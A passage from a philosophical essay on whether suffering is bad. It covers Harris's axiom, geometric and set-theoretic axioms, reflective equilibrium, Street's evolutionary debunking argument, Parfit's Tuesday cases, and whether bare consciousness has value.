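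Born's objection is strongest against the claim that *only* well-being matters, which the worst possible misery does little to support. Warren imagines a mechanic who sprays a car's engine with rust remover and ignores the broken radio. The mechanic explains that a completely rusted car is the worst possible car, so a car's condition must depend entirely on rust. Even if he is right about the worst car, other things can go wrong with a car. Similarly, a person can agree that universal agony would be terrible and still care about justice for its own sake. Warren asks whether we would be tempted to press a button that gave Stalin bad wifi in an otherwise comfortable afterlife. Someone who is tempted may think that a small misery can make things worse for Stalin without making the world morally worse.

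The objection is much weaker against the modest claim that the worst possible misery is bad. Born can point to rival theories of the highest good, but hardly any of them implies that universal agony would be acceptable. Harris's assumption is about as safe as any in ethics, but he has no reason to offer someone who rejects it. The comparison with science doesn't supply one, because someone indifferent to misery can still be a good chemist.

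Harris sometimes seems to argue for his axiom from the meaning of words. He says that telling people they "should" avoid pointless misery adds nothing to the phrase "pointless misery". If this is true, his axiom is close to a definition, and he doesn't need to presuppose it. But a doubter can then raise Moore's open question again, accepting the definition and asking why anyone should avoid what it describes. Harris answers that there "need be no imperative to be good". In that case, someone who ignores other people's misery can agree with everything Harris says and go on ignoring it.

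### The parallel postulate

Mathematicians have long experience of what happens when someone rejects an axiom, most famously Euclid's parallel postulate. Euclid assumed that if a straight line crosses two others, and the inner angles on one side add up to less than 180 degrees, the two lines will meet on that side when extended far enough.

Euclid's parallel postulate sounds obvious, but it is more complicated than his other postulates, and for some two thousand years mathematicians tried to derive it from them. In the nineteenth century they learned why they had failed. In hyperbolic geometry, the other postulates hold but this one does not, and two lines can lean towards each other and never meet. Hyperbolic geometry is consistent if Euclid's geometry is.

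Physicists can investigate whether the parallel postulate holds for light rays in space. But in *Objectivity and Evaluation*, Clarke-Doane calls the question of whether it is true misconceived when it is about pure mathematics. The postulate is true of Euclidean lines and false of hyperbolic ones, and there is nothing more to find out. A mathematician can avoid confusion by saying which kind of line is under discussion.

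So two rival sets of axioms can each be consistent. This is also true of axioms about value, as a very small system of ethics can show.

### A system with the signs reversed

Suppose the system has three rules:

1. Suffering is bad in itself, in proportion to how unpleasant it is.
2. Pleasure is good in itself, in proportion to how pleasant it is.
3. The best option is the one with the highest total of good minus bad, and people should choose it.

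To reverse the system, we swap "good" and "bad" in the rules about suffering and pleasure, so that suffering is good and pleasure is bad, but keep the rule that people should choose whatever is best.

Suppose a dentist has to pull a tooth and can do it in three ways, all of which leave the patient equally healthy. The units of pleasure and suffering are invented.

| Option | Pleasure | Suffering | Original score | Reversed score |
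|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anaesthetic and music | 2 | 1 | +1 | −1 |
| Anaesthetic only | 0 | 1 | −1 | +1 |
| No anaesthetic | 0 | 9 | −9 | +9 |

Under the original system, the dentist should use the anaesthetic and put on some music, while under the reversed system, the dentist should turn off the music and pull the tooth without anaesthetic.

The original system can't rank one option both above and below another, because it gives each option a single number. The reversed system multiplies each number by −1, which reverses the ranking but still leaves each option with a single number, so it is consistent if the original is. Mathematicians use a similar method to show that hyperbolic geometry is as consistent as Euclid's. They build a model of hyperbolic geometry within Euclidean geometry, so any contradiction in hyperbolic geometry would produce one in Euclidean geometry too.

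The two systems also agree on every descriptive fact, including how much the tooth hurts. They are equally simple and cover the same cases. No observation of the patient could show that one was right and the other wrong.

Followers of the reversed system, who call suffering "good", would withhold anaesthetic from their patients, so they disagree with us about what to do. If they still gave the anaesthetic, a critic would be right to suspect that they were only using the word oddly.

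The system is a horrible way to think, but it is neither contradictory nor self-defeating. A dentist who followed it and took satisfaction in a day of painful extractions would have to count that satisfaction against the day's work, and would also want patients to live a long time, since the dead don't suffer.

### Why two geometries can coexist and two ethics cannot

Mathematicians do not have to choose between Euclidean and hyperbolic geometry, and perhaps we do not have to choose between the two systems of ethics. In *Objectivity in Ethics and Mathematics*, Clarke-Doane imagines a philosopher who convinces us that every consistent ethical theory is true of its own subject, as every consistent geometry is. Besides goodness there would be another property, "shgoodness", and each of our two systems would correctly describe one of these properties. The anaesthetic in our example would then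 be good but not shgood.

That would settle the matter in geometry, but the dentist still has to decide whether to pick up the needle. Clarke-Doane gives the example of a person who can kill one to save five. Suppose we learn that this person ought to kill the one but ought* not to, where "ought*" is a rival concept. The person can still wonder whether to do what they ought to do or what they ought* to do. Adding that they have a reason to kill the one doesn't help, because someone can define "reason*" in the same way.

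Clarke-Doane concludes that the remaining question is what to do, which needs a single answer because a person can do only one thing. An engineer may also have to choose a geometry for a calculation, but that is also a question about what to do, and choosing one geometry would not show that the other was false.

In *Précis of Morality and Mathematics* (2024), Clarke-Doane concludes that practical questions are objective but that no facts answer them. They are objective in the sense that people cannot settle them by agreeing to talk about different things. Philosophers usually suppose that if moral questions have objective answers, moral facts provide them. On Clarke-Doane's view, someone who knew all the facts about what is good would still have to decide what to do.

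This assumes that the two concepts are on a par. The philosopher Matti Eklund sees serious problems with that idea, although he has raised a similar challenge himself. A moral realist could also reply that inventing the word "reason*" does not create anything that counts in favour of hurting the patient. That seems right, but a follower of the reversed system would say the same about our word "reason". The realist needs a way to show that our word, and not theirs, picks out what really matters.

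The comparison with geometry therefore gives the fourth camp little support. Mathematicians who adopt different postulates about parallel lines can all be right, but if people adopt different postulates about suffering, some of them will leave patients in agony. We need a reason beyond consistency to prefer one postulate about suffering to another.

### How mathematicians support an axiom

Set theory, the theory of collections, is a better model than geometry for this purpose. Mathematicians can express almost all of their subject in it. Many of them believe that each question in set theory has one right answer, and therefore that an axiom could be consistent but false. They need grounds, then, for accepting some axioms and rejecting others.

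Maddy (1988), in *Believing the Axioms. I*, argues that obviousness can no longer fully explain why mathematicians accept axioms, though students often suppose it does. Mathematicians once found it obvious that every property determines a set, the set of things that have it. But this leads to a contradiction, since the set of all sets that are not members of themselves would be a member of itself if and only if it was not. Mathematicians have also considered new axioms that even their supporters do not find obvious.

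*On a form of intrinsic optimism in Set Theory* (Muñoz Pérez, 2025) describes the logician Kurt Gödel's distinction between two ways to support an axiom. Support is intrinsic when the axiom follows from a proper understanding of the concepts in it. Gödel thought we have something like a perception of sets, because the axioms "force themselves upon us as being true". Support is extrinsic when it comes from the axiom's consequences. For example, an axiom might greatly simplify the proofs of results mathematicians can already prove without it, and provide powerful methods for solving other problems. Gödel thought that if an axiom did enough of this, mathematicians would have to accept it in the same way as a well-established physical theory, even if it was not compelling in itself.

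Mathematicians have used both kinds of support for the axiom of choice. According to this axiom, it is possible to pick one member from each set in any collection of non-empty sets, even if there are infinitely many sets and no rule for picking. Ernst Zermelo caused an uproar when he based a proof on it in 1904. He defended the axiom as intuitively evident and necessary for science. As evidence that people found it compelling, he pointed out that mathematicians had used it for years without stating it. Maddy says that even some of its harshest critics had used it without noticing.

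Both kinds of support have difficulties. Muñoz Pérez doubts that we can study how axioms "force themselves upon us", and warns that critics can dismiss appeals to bare self-evidence as subjective. In *On Forms of Justification in Set Theory*, Barton, Ternullo and Venturi argue that the usual distinction between the two kinds is neither clear nor precise enough. Clarke-Doane adds that if set theory has one right answer, its axioms are hardly more self-evident than those of ethics. He quotes a mathematician who thought that the axiom of infinity (that there is an infinite set), which is among the most important in mathematics, had "scarcely any claim to self-evidence at all".

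If mathematicians may accept axioms on these grounds, it would be unfair to demand more of ethics. Both kinds of support favour the original system over the reversed one. Most people find it compelling that suffering is bad, and hardly anyone finds it compelling that it is good. This is the kind of support Sidgwick wanted for his axioms. The original system also implies things that people accept without having derived them from any system, such as that nobody should burn a cat for fun and that dentists were right to adopt anaesthetics. The reversed system implies the opposite.

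Logic aside, the objection to the reversed system is that it conflicts with almost everything people believe about particular cases. Its defender can answer by reversing those beliefs as well. Ethics is worse off than mathematics here. People who disagree about the axiom of choice still agree about a great deal of ordinary arithmetic, which gives them common ground for comparing the axiom's consequences. A person who thought it was good to burn the cat would share very little moral ground with us.

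### Reflective equilibrium

Most people share some moral ground, and moral philosophers usually start from it. Their main method is reflective equilibrium, which the American philosopher John Rawls described in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, a person begins with judgements they are confident about and looks for general principles that explain them. Where a principle and a judgement conflict, they change whichever seems less credible after reflection. The process ends, if it ever does, when the principles and judgements agree.

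Suppose a woman starts with the principle that suffering is bad and that people should always prevent it. She also judges that parents are right to have their children vaccinated, although the needle hurts. She keeps this judgement and weakens the principle, now holding that suffering is bad in itself but sometimes worth accepting. She has also always boiled lobsters alive and seen nothing wrong with it. Then she reads some biology and comes to believe that lobsters probably feel pain. This time she keeps the principle and changes her mind about boiling them alive.

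Rawls distinguished a narrow and a wide version of the method. In the narrow version, a person finds principles that fit their existing judgements and smooths out only a few irregularities. In the wide version, they also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant theories from other subjects, as the woman did when she read about lobsters. Any of their original judgements may change. Rawls doubted that anyone could consider every principle and argument, so in practice people can only move closer to a wide equilibrium.

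Rawls accepted as starting points only judgements that people had made when they were well informed and calm and had nothing to gain from the answer. These conditions cause problems when the subject is suffering. A man in agony is not calm, so the method would set aside what he thinks about pain just when he is best placed to know what it is like. Everybody also has something to gain from a rule that their own suffering matters.

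This method can support "suffering is bad" without deriving it from anything more basic. The claim explains many judgements that people already hold, can survive comparison with its rivals, and can improve people's other beliefs, as it did with the lobsters. People who use the method need not treat the claim as certain, and could restrict it if, say, Jollimore's argument about grief turned out to be correct.

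### Whether the method only tidies up prejudice

Critics object that if the method starts with bad judgements, it will produce bad principles. The philosopher Richard Brandt complained that nobody had given a reason to think that people's most confident moral beliefs are the most likely to be true. Other critics suspect that the judgements come from prejudice, or from emotions that evolved in circumstances very different from ours. Even training may not help much. In one study reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the order and wording of moral problems influenced professional philosophers' answers, and neither expertise nor being asked to reflect reduced the effect.

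A slaveholder might have believed that slavery was right and that enslaved people felt less pain than he did. These beliefs fit together well, so the narrow method would have given him a neater version of what he already thought.

Defenders answer that the wide method would have challenged the slaveholder's beliefs more. Evidence from physiology would have undermined his belief about pain, and evidence from psychology would have shown him that people readily believe what benefits them. *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* (Knight, 2006) argues that background theories like these, together with other people's beliefs, can remove bias from judgements. The philosopher Norman Daniels added that a background theory must have independent support, so a theory of physiology that the slaveholder had accepted only because it justified slavery would not have counted.

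This reply works well when only one group holds the prejudice, because other people can notice it. Slaveholders' views look suspicious partly because they served slaveholders' interests. The belief that suffering is bad is harder to check this way. Rich and poor people share it, as do people in very different societies, so it is unlikely to merely serve some group's interests. But, as with the intuitionists' appeal to agreement, comparing groups cannot reveal a bias that everyone shares. The best evidence that the belief is more than self-interest is that people accept it even to their own disadvantage, like the woman who gave up boiling lobsters alive and gained nothing by it.

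Critics also complain that the wide method can absorb any criticism. If someone shows that a type of judgement is unreliable, the method's defenders agree and add this finding to the theories that a person should consider. The philosopher Peter Singer called the method "close to vacuous" for this reason. T. M. Scanlon, who defends the method, largely accepts this description but points out that the method still rules some things out, such as deciding in advance that one class of judgements needs no testing or that another should not be considered. This makes the procedure fair, but its conclusions depend mostly on the arguments that people bring to it.

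The reversed system is a harder test. A man might sincerely judge, in every case he considers, that suffering is good and pleasure is bad, while knowing as much physiology and psychology as we do. He could work through every principle and argument and reach his own equilibrium, with the reversed rules at its centre.

Scanlon denies that we would have to call this man's principles justified just because he used the method conscientiously. He advises people who reach different equilibria to find where they diverged and ask which of them judged better at that point. This advice is useful with most opponents, since the divergence may come from a mistake about biology or an argument that one side had not heard. But with this man, we would go back to the first case either of us considered, perhaps a child with a burned hand, and find that we had already disagreed about whether the child's pain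 was bad.

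## The view that value depends on attitudes, and the argument from evolution

If a man knows everything we know about burns and still approves of the child's burned hand, there seems to be nothing left to tell him. Philosophers in the fifth camp explain this by holding that things are good or bad only because someone values them, so he has missed no fact about the child's pain. If they are right, there is no fact that suffering is bad regardless of how anyone feels about it, so nobody can prove that it is, and nobody should assume it either.

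When the child touches the stove, the burn damages the skin, the child feels it and desperately wants it to stop, and the father rushes to the cold tap. An extra fact that the pain is bad, whatever anyone feels about it, would explain none of this. Attitudes are much harder to leave out of an account of value. If no creature had ever minded anything that happened to it, it is hard to say what could have gone badly. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), the American philosopher Sharon Street concludes that "before life began, nothing was valuable".

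Realists can answer that facts about value, like facts about numbers, aren't supposed to cause anything. But then they need to explain how people come to know facts about value, and Street thinks evolution makes that very hard to do.

### Hume, Mackie and Street

Hume observed in *Concerning Moral Sentiment* that Euclid described every property of the circle without mentioning its beauty. He thought the beauty was the effect of the figure on a mind like ours, and was not in any part of the line. He had already traced vice similarly to the observer's disapproval, and he thought people share such feelings because they are built alike. On this account people can still call a migraine bad, as long as they don't think it would be bad even if nobody had any feelings about it.

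In *Ethics* (1977), the Australian philosopher J. L. Mackie argued that people who make an ordinary moral claim, such as "cruelty is wrong", mean that it is true whatever anyone feels. He believed that nothing is wrong in that sense, so all such claims are false. This view is called the error theory.

Mackie had two main arguments against objective values. The first was that moral codes vary with ways of life, and that the way of life usually comes first. He thought people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, not the other way round. The second was that objective values would be very strange. Merely knowing about one would have to give a person a motive to act, whatever they already wanted, and nothing else in the universe is like that. Mackie still thought people could make useful moral rules, and denied only that they discover them.

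Street's alternative is constructivism. On the version she sketches, a person has a reason to do something if they would judge so in reflective equilibrium, when their values fit together and fit the facts. People can therefore be mistaken, as a man who thinks that foreigners deserve worse treatment is if that judgement would not survive comparison with everything else he values. Greif (2025), in *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism*, raises five objections to the theory but describes its appeal in similar terms, as a view that is supposed to assume nothing about what is valuable while still allowing people to be wrong about what is true for them.

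The claim that it is bad to burn a cat for fun comes, on Hume's view, from a feeling that nearly everyone shares. Mackie would call the claim false if it means that burning the cat is bad whatever anyone feels. Street would call it true for anyone whose values would condemn burning the cat if they were consistent and well informed.

### Nietzsche on judging life

Friedrich Nietzsche had a related doubt about judgements on life as a whole. In *Twilight of the Idols* (1889), he wrote that the wisest men of every age, including Socrates, had judged life to be worthless. He asked what was wrong with these men rather than whether they were right, and suspected that they were in decline. The essay *Why Even Mind?* quotes his view that judgements for or against life can never be true and "have value only as symptoms".

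Nietzsche argued that nobody is in a position to estimate the value of life. The living have a stake in the answer, like someone judging their own lawsuit, and the dead cannot judge anything. A judge would need to stand outside life and also know it as well as everyone who has ever lived.

An interest in a question does not always make someone a bad judge of it. A patient has a strong interest in whether the anaesthetic has worked, and is also the best person to ask. Nietzsche's point is better when the question is about life itself, because nobody can remember not existing and compare it with being alive, whereas the patient can remember how the tooth felt before the injection. The point counts equally against optimists and pessimists.

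*Why Even Mind?* tries to answer the question anyway, by arguing that pleasure is good and that only the living can have it. But it concedes that "life gives me pleasure" means little more than "I like life". Philosophers in the fifth camp would expect this, since they think the explanation stops at liking.

### Street's Darwinian dilemma

Street's argument from evolution is directed at moral realists, who believe that some things are good or bad independently of all our attitudes. It has five steps:

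1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value.
2. Realists must say either that this influence had nothing to do with the independent truths about value, or that it led people towards them.
3. If it had nothing to do with them, most of our beliefs about value are probably false.
4. If it led people towards them, that is a scientific hypothesis, and a better one is available.
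5. Therefore we should give up realism.

To support the first step, Street points out that people almost everywhere believe that survival is worth some effort, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should help those who have helped them. Creatures who believed the opposite would walk off cliffs and attack their young, so they would leave few descendants. Chimpanzees also seem inclined to help those who have groomed them or shared food.

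Street thinks people inherit basic tendencies, similar to the pull a bird may feel towards feeding its chicks, rather than beliefs. These tendencies influence the judgements people later put into words. If we had evolved more like lions, whose males often kill cubs that are not their own, we would probably think differently about infanticide.

A realist might say that selection had nothing to do with the truth about value. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat, which would then arrive only by luck. Street argues that careful reflection wouldn't solve the problem, because people can only test some of their values against others, and selection has influenced them all. The values they used to find errors would be as suspect as the values they were testing. This is a more specific version of the worry that reflective equilibrium only makes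 people's prejudices consistent with one another.

The realist could instead say that selection favoured ancestors who could recognise truths about value, which Street calls the tracking account. On her own adaptive link account, a value judgement is useful because it connects a situation with a response, much as a reflex pulls a hand away from a hot surface. Parents who thought they should care for their children cared for them, and so had more surviving descendants, whether or not the judgement was true.

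Street gives three reasons for preferring her account. It is simpler, because it doesn't mention independent truths about value. It is also clearer about how value judgments helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. Animals benefit from noticing fires and predators because these can harm them, but a fact about what ought to be can't physically harm an animal. Finally, her account explains more, such as why people tend to favour their own group. If we think that favouring our own group is wrong, the tracking account can't explain this tendency as the recognition of a truth.

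Naturalists such as Sinhababu and Rawlette identify goodness with pleasure, which animals can plainly detect, so they may seem to avoid the evolutionary argument. Street answers that people have to use their existing values to decide which natural feature goodness is, and natural selection has influenced those values too. A realist could also say that knowledge of value is a by-product of some other ability, as knowledge of astrophysics is. Street thinks such a specialised ability is unlikely to have appeared by accident, just as nobody would believe that the human eye did.

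Street admits that the biology is speculative and makes her argument conditional on it. She also thinks any good scientific explanation of our values would raise the same problem, as long as it did not mention independent truths about value. The fourth step is open to more doubt. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to a tracking account are flawed, and that realists can therefore resist the dilemma.

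### Whether pain is bad or only disliked

Realists often offer pain as their safest example. They argue that evolution explains why burns hurt, and that hurting is bad by its nature, so natural selection made us aware of at least one truth about value that doesn't depend on our attitudes. In reply, Street considers only whether a person's pain gives that person a reason to stop it. If realists can't show that it does, they have little hope of showing that it gives anyone else a reason.

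Street asks what they mean by "pain". They might mean a kind of sensation that people usually dislike but could, in principle, enjoy. She imagines a patient with a broken leg who takes a drug that stops the sensation from bothering him, and then a miracle drug that makes him like it. He should still let the leg heal, because he wants to walk. But it is hard to believe that the sensation itself gives him a reason to get rid of it.

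A realist could insist that it does. Street then returns to evolution. An animal that enjoyed the feeling of its bones breaking would have had few descendants, so we would expect people to think such sensations are bad whether or not they are.

Realists might instead mean that a sensation is a pain only if the creature that has it dislikes it. Disliking a sensation need not involve reflection, since even a grizzly bear can do it. Street finds this definition plausible. She compares "pain" with "Juliet's beloved", which refers to Romeo but fits him only because Juliet loves him. On this definition, patients who take a drug and then say they have the same sensation but don't mind it are no longer in pain. But the definition also means that pain is bad at least partly because of the sufferer's attitude. Street thinks the same argument works for pleasure.

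The argument makes it hard to believe that pain would be bad if nobody disliked it even in this basic way. A realist can concede this and still say that whenever a creature has a sensation it dislikes, its state is bad, whatever anyone goes on to think about it. The British philosopher Derek Parfit, a leading realist, thought that the state of having a sensation one dislikes is bad, rather than the sensation itself. If a prisoner with toothache came to believe that his pain didn't matter, Parfit could say that he was wrong, because he would still dislike how the tooth felt.

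Street would not call this view realism about pain, because it makes pain's badness depend on an attitude. So the dispute is partly about the word "realism", but there is also a substantive disagreement. For a constructivist, the prisoner's dislike of the toothache is one of the attitudes he starts from, and his other values could in principle overrule it. Parfit would say that if they did, the prisoner would be making a mistake.

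### Attempts to save pleasure and pain

In *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, de Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012) accept that evolution discredits many moral beliefs but try to protect the principle that everyone's good matters equally. Evolution would hardly have favoured people who cared as much about strangers as about their own children. They think we believe this principle because we can reason, an ability that helped our ancestors solve other problems and then led people to some truths that do nothing for survival.

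But the principle does not tell us what is good for anyone. Kahane objects in *Evolution and Impartiality* (2014) that the belief that pain is bad is about the easiest to explain by evolution. If an evolutionary explanation discredits partiality towards our own children, it discredits this belief too. The theories of well-being most likely to survive would be ones that offered our ancestors no obvious advantage, such as the view that the good life consists of celibate communion with God, which few utilitarians would want to maximise.

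De Lazari-Radek and Singer answered briefly that if evolution can explain away every theory of well-being, this gives no theory an advantage over the others and does not show that they are all false. Kahane compares this to a cult whose followers disagree about why their leader is great. If they learn that they admire him only because someone brainwashed them, they should not resume their disagreement, because they have lost their reason for thinking him great at all.

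They could also say that people can see by reason that pain is bad, however evolution has shaped their beliefs. But parents can also say they see by reason that they owe more to their own children. Kahane makes a similar point about introspection, which Sinhababu exempts when he uses evolution to argue against other moral beliefs. Evolution can explain why people in pain are strongly inclined to believe that pain is bad, so they can't be confident that this belief comes from introspection alone.

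Bramble (2017), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments and Our Shared Hatred of Pain*, defends de Lazari-Radek and Singer by arguing that natural selection probably did not directly favour the belief that pain is bad. An animal that already hates pain has enough motive to avoid it. The belief would add little, and might even do harm if it made the animal seek relief when it should be protecting its young. Natural selection may instead have favoured the hatred, and the belief may have followed.

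But Bramble thinks the hatred could have come first. Perhaps early creatures already hated pain, but injuries did not yet hurt them. Some were then born with a mutation that made injury painful, and they survived better because they avoided injury. In that case evolution made injury painful but did not make us hate pain. Bramble suggests that creatures hated pain because it was bad, and that even simple ones could somehow respond to its badness.

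Bramble's account does not explain the original hatred biologically, although an animal needs a nervous system to hate anything, and nervous systems evolved. Bramble considers the alternative that the feeling and the hatred evolved together, as a simple way of avoiding many dangers at once, and admits that this would discredit the belief that pain is bad. The objection to this alternative is that any feeling could then have served this purpose, whereas pain seems to deserve our hatred. But if disliking a sensation is part of what makes it painful, as Street thinks, there was never a neutral feeling that animals came to hate. Bramble has shown that the evolutionary story is less certain than Kahane supposes, but gives little reason to prefer the realist one.

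### Whether debunking proves too much

Some realists reply that arguments like Street's would also discredit beliefs that nobody should give up. Looking back at the debate, Crisp (2025) gives the example of arithmetic in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*. Mathematical ability was useful to our ancestors too, but this is no reason to doubt that 7 + 5 = 12.

The comparison is not exact. If someone saw seven wolves go into a wood, then five more, and expected to meet ten, we would have to say that there were twelve wolves to explain why the mistake was dangerous. But we can explain why hating burns was useful without saying that burns are bad.

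Skarsaune (2011) argues in *Darwin and moral realism* that evolution poses no new problem for realists. Kahane applies this argument to pain. If pain is bad, evolution led us to a true belief, although its truth had nothing to do with why it was useful. If pain is not bad, realists who think it is are mistaken, but they always faced that risk.

This helps only people who may assume that pain is bad while they answer Street. Kahane notes that the assumption can look like begging the question. Its defenders reply that nobody can show that eyesight is reliable without relying on perception at some point, so forbidding this sort of assumption would leave us doubting everything. But a believer in the reversed system of ethics could argue in the same way that if suffering is good, evolution misled nearly everyone and he is a lucky exception. So the reply lets people keep a belief they already have,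 but gives a doubter no reason to share it.

The lecture handout *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street’s Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) describes a common objection to Street's argument. If the argument works, it seems to show that what we have reason to believe also depends on our attitudes, which many philosophers find absurd. Street accepts this conclusion. According to *Street on evolution and the normativity of epistemic reasons* (2015), she has argued separately that no reasons for belief hold independently of everyone's attitudes.

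This makes Street's position consistent, but it also means that someone who did not care about evidence at all might have no reason to accept the theory of evolution, or her argument from it. Street can reply that hardly anyone is like that, and that she needs to convince only her readers, who do care about evidence.

A person who is certain that suffering is bad may even have a reason to side with Street. As Kahane reconstructs her argument, realism and evolution together imply that we don't know anything about value. So if we do know that suffering is bad, and we accept evolution, we have to reject realism. A realist who thinks Skarsaune's answer is legitimate will reject the first premise. But someone who rejects that answer might find it easier to give up the belief that value is independent of our attitudes than the belief that agony is bad.

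### The man who does not care about future Tuesdays

Parfit thought attitude-dependent views have absurd consequences. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he described a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the normal way, except those that fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over slight pain on Wednesday. He knows the agony will hurt, and when Tuesday comes he will mind it as much as anyone would. Parfit thought this preference was plainly irrational. But if reasons depend on what a person values, and the man's values are consistent, it is hard to say what is wrong with it.

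Street replied in her article "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference", and the blog post *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) describes her answer. If the man starts to care about the pain when Tuesday begins, he acts against his own plans. He arranges an agonising operation on Monday and tries to escape from it on Tuesday, almost as if a different person took over his body once a week.

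Street also imagines a more consistent man, Indy, who does not care about Tuesday's pain even on Tuesday. He feels detached from it, like a monk walking over hot coals. Street thinks Indy seems less irrational once we picture him in detail, because he does not really suffer on Tuesdays.

The blog post objects that this changes the example. If Indy does not suffer on Tuesdays, his experiences then are different from those on other days, and it makes sense to care less about them. To test whether the day itself could matter, pain on Tuesday has to feel as bad as it would on any other day. Suppose Indy must choose between moderate suffering on Wednesday and intense suffering on Tuesday, and scientists will brainwash him into believing that Tuesday is Wednesday so that he can't detach himself. If he chooses the moderate suffering, he does care about suffering on Tuesdays after all, and if he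 chooses the intense suffering, he seems as irrational as Parfit's man.

This is a good objection to the claim that Indy is sensible. Street can still say that if he chooses Tuesday, and the choice fits everything else he values, he is strange but not mistaken. She calls such people ideally coherent eccentrics. We find it hard to believe that they are not mistaken, perhaps because we have never met one. Anyone we met who talked like this would probably be confused or would regret the choice on Tuesday.

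Most people would rather have had a painful operation yesterday than face one tomorrow, and many think this preference is reasonable. If it can matter whether pain is past or future, realists also have to explain why it can't matter whether it falls on a Tuesday. Podgorski (2025), in *Rationality and Time Bias*, says that it is surprisingly hard to justify our ordinary views about which preferences about the timing of pain are rational. Still, hardly anyone who reads about the Tuesday man thinks his choice is as good as ours, and Street has to explain this reaction without agreeing with it.

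### The man who does not care about future agony

In his other challenge, in *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit imagines a man who has no wish to avoid future agony, whenever it would occur. As T. R. Edward sets out the argument, the first premise is that the man has a reason to avoid this agony. The second is that he has no such reason if people have reasons to do only what would satisfy their present desires. Parfit concluded that this theory of reasons is false.

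The argument works best against theories that count only what a person wants now. Once the agony begins, the man will want it to stop, because nobody can be in agony without minding it. If a theory also counts future desires, that later desire could give him a reason today to avoid the agony. But a defender of such a theory would need to explain why the man should care today about what he will want tomorrow, if none of his present values give him a reason to.

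Street can say more about anyone we are likely to meet, because her constructivism does more than add up desires. Suppose a man skips the dentist and says he doesn't care about next month's toothache. He probably hasn't imagined it properly. He may also want to sleep and to enjoy his holiday, and an abscess would spoil both. If he thought carefully about this, he would want to avoid the toothache, so on Street's view he already has a reason to book an appointment.

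Parfit can remove all these features. He can give the man a vivid imagination and no plans that the agony would upset. If the man's indifference survives every test of consistency, Street has to say that the man has no reason to avoid the agony. Most people will find this hard to accept, and the case is probably the best argument against her view. Its strength depends on whether our conviction that such a man has a reason to avoid agony is an insight or, as Street would suspect, a product of evolution in creatures who were never like him.

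### Whether valuing conscious life becomes arbitrary

Value could depend on attitudes without being arbitrary, because people don't choose all their attitudes. Nobody decides to hate toothache the way they might decide to call heads in a coin toss, and people can't stop hating it by choosing to.

On Street's view, people can also be wrong about what is valuable, so their judgments about value are not arbitrary like the result of a coin toss. A man who says that his life is worth nothing may be overlooking how much he cares about his daughter, or depression may be hiding from him much of what he cares about when he is well. Others can point him to reasons he already has.

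Our attitudes depend on how we happened to evolve, and creatures with a different history might have valued other things. But this does not make our attitudes optional for us. A woman's love for her son depends on her having had that particular child, and it would be odd for her to love him less because of this. She does not need to believe that every rational being would love him too. In the same way, people can go on enjoying their lives and helping those in pain without believing that these things have value independently of anyone's attitudes.

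Street can say much less to someone who really does not value conscious life. If he has the facts right, and nothing else he cares about gives him a reason to value it, she can't tell him that he is making a mistake. The same is true of a man who cares about his own pain but not about anyone else's. Korsgaard hoped to show that such a person is inconsistent, because anyone who acts for reasons must value all sentient beings. Without such an argument, Street can explain why the rest of us have reason to stop him from hurting people, but she can't show that he has any reason to stop.

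A realist can at least say that someone who looks at the child's burned hand and feels nothing is wrong. This may not change his mind, since he can deny the realist's axiom as easily as he ignores our feelings. But many people also want it to be true that he has missed something, and on Street's view he may not have.

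## Whether consciousness is valuable apart from what is felt

The five camps have mostly argued about experiences that feel good or bad, but much of conscious life feels neutral. A man waiting for a bus may see the grey road and hear an engine without enjoying or minding either. Some philosophers think it is still good that he is conscious.

On what Lee calls the positive view, consciousness itself is good. Defenders of this view can allow that an experience's unpleasantness sometimes outweighs this value. On the neutral view, consciousness itself is neither good nor bad, and an experience is good or bad only because of its particular character. On the negative view, consciousness is intrinsically bad, so even a blissful experience is bad in one respect. All three views are compatible with different accounts of what value ultimately is, including the view that it depends on attitudes.

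### Nagel's remainder and Siewert's choice

Nagel held that consciousness is valuable apart from what is felt. He wrote in *Mortal Questions* that what remains when the good and bad elements of experience are set aside is "emphatically positive", and that experience itself supplies this extra value.

But if we take the pleasures and pains out of an ordinary life, the person still recognises friends, follows arguments and remembers being a child. The philosopher Jonathan Glover, whom Lee quotes, suspected that mere consciousness seems valuable only when people fail to distinguish it from more sophisticated kinds of consciousness. Someone who agrees with Nagel that what remains is valuable may therefore be valuing thought and memory rather than mere consciousness.

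The philosopher Charles Siewert tried to show that people value consciousness for its own sake with a thought experiment, which Shepherd quotes at length in *Consciousness and Moral Status*. You can either go on living as you are or have an operation that permanently removes your consciousness and changes nothing else. After the operation you would be what philosophers call a zombie. You would still work, tell jokes and recognise your friends, and you would keep every other benefit that consciousness normally brings, but there would be nothing it was like to be you. Siewert thinks most people would refuse the operation, which suggests that they don't value consciousness only for its usefulness.

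Shepherd agrees that most people would refuse the operation, but thinks their refusal doesn't show what they value about consciousness. The operation would remove the taste of food and the sound of music as well as bare consciousness, and a person might refuse it only to keep such tastes and sounds. Siewert himself concludes only that people value sometimes having some conscious experiences.

In *The Value of Consciousness*, Kriegel offers a harder choice between a medical procedure that turns you into a zombie tonight and a conscious life with considerably more frustration and pain than pleasure from now on. Kriegel thinks most people would choose the unpleasant life, as long as the pain was not overwhelming, and infers that we value being conscious as such.

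This is a better argument than Siewert's, because the balance of pleasure over pain can't explain the choice. But the unpleasant life would still contain much besides bare consciousness. A woman might choose it to watch her daughter grow up, or out of curiosity about what would happen next. Kriegel mentions Willem van der Deijl, who counts novelty and self-understanding as goods of experience besides pleasure. People also dread death, and the procedure may frighten them for the same reason. To learn whether they value consciousness itself, we would have to remove much more from the life they are choosing.

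### Why good examples are not enough

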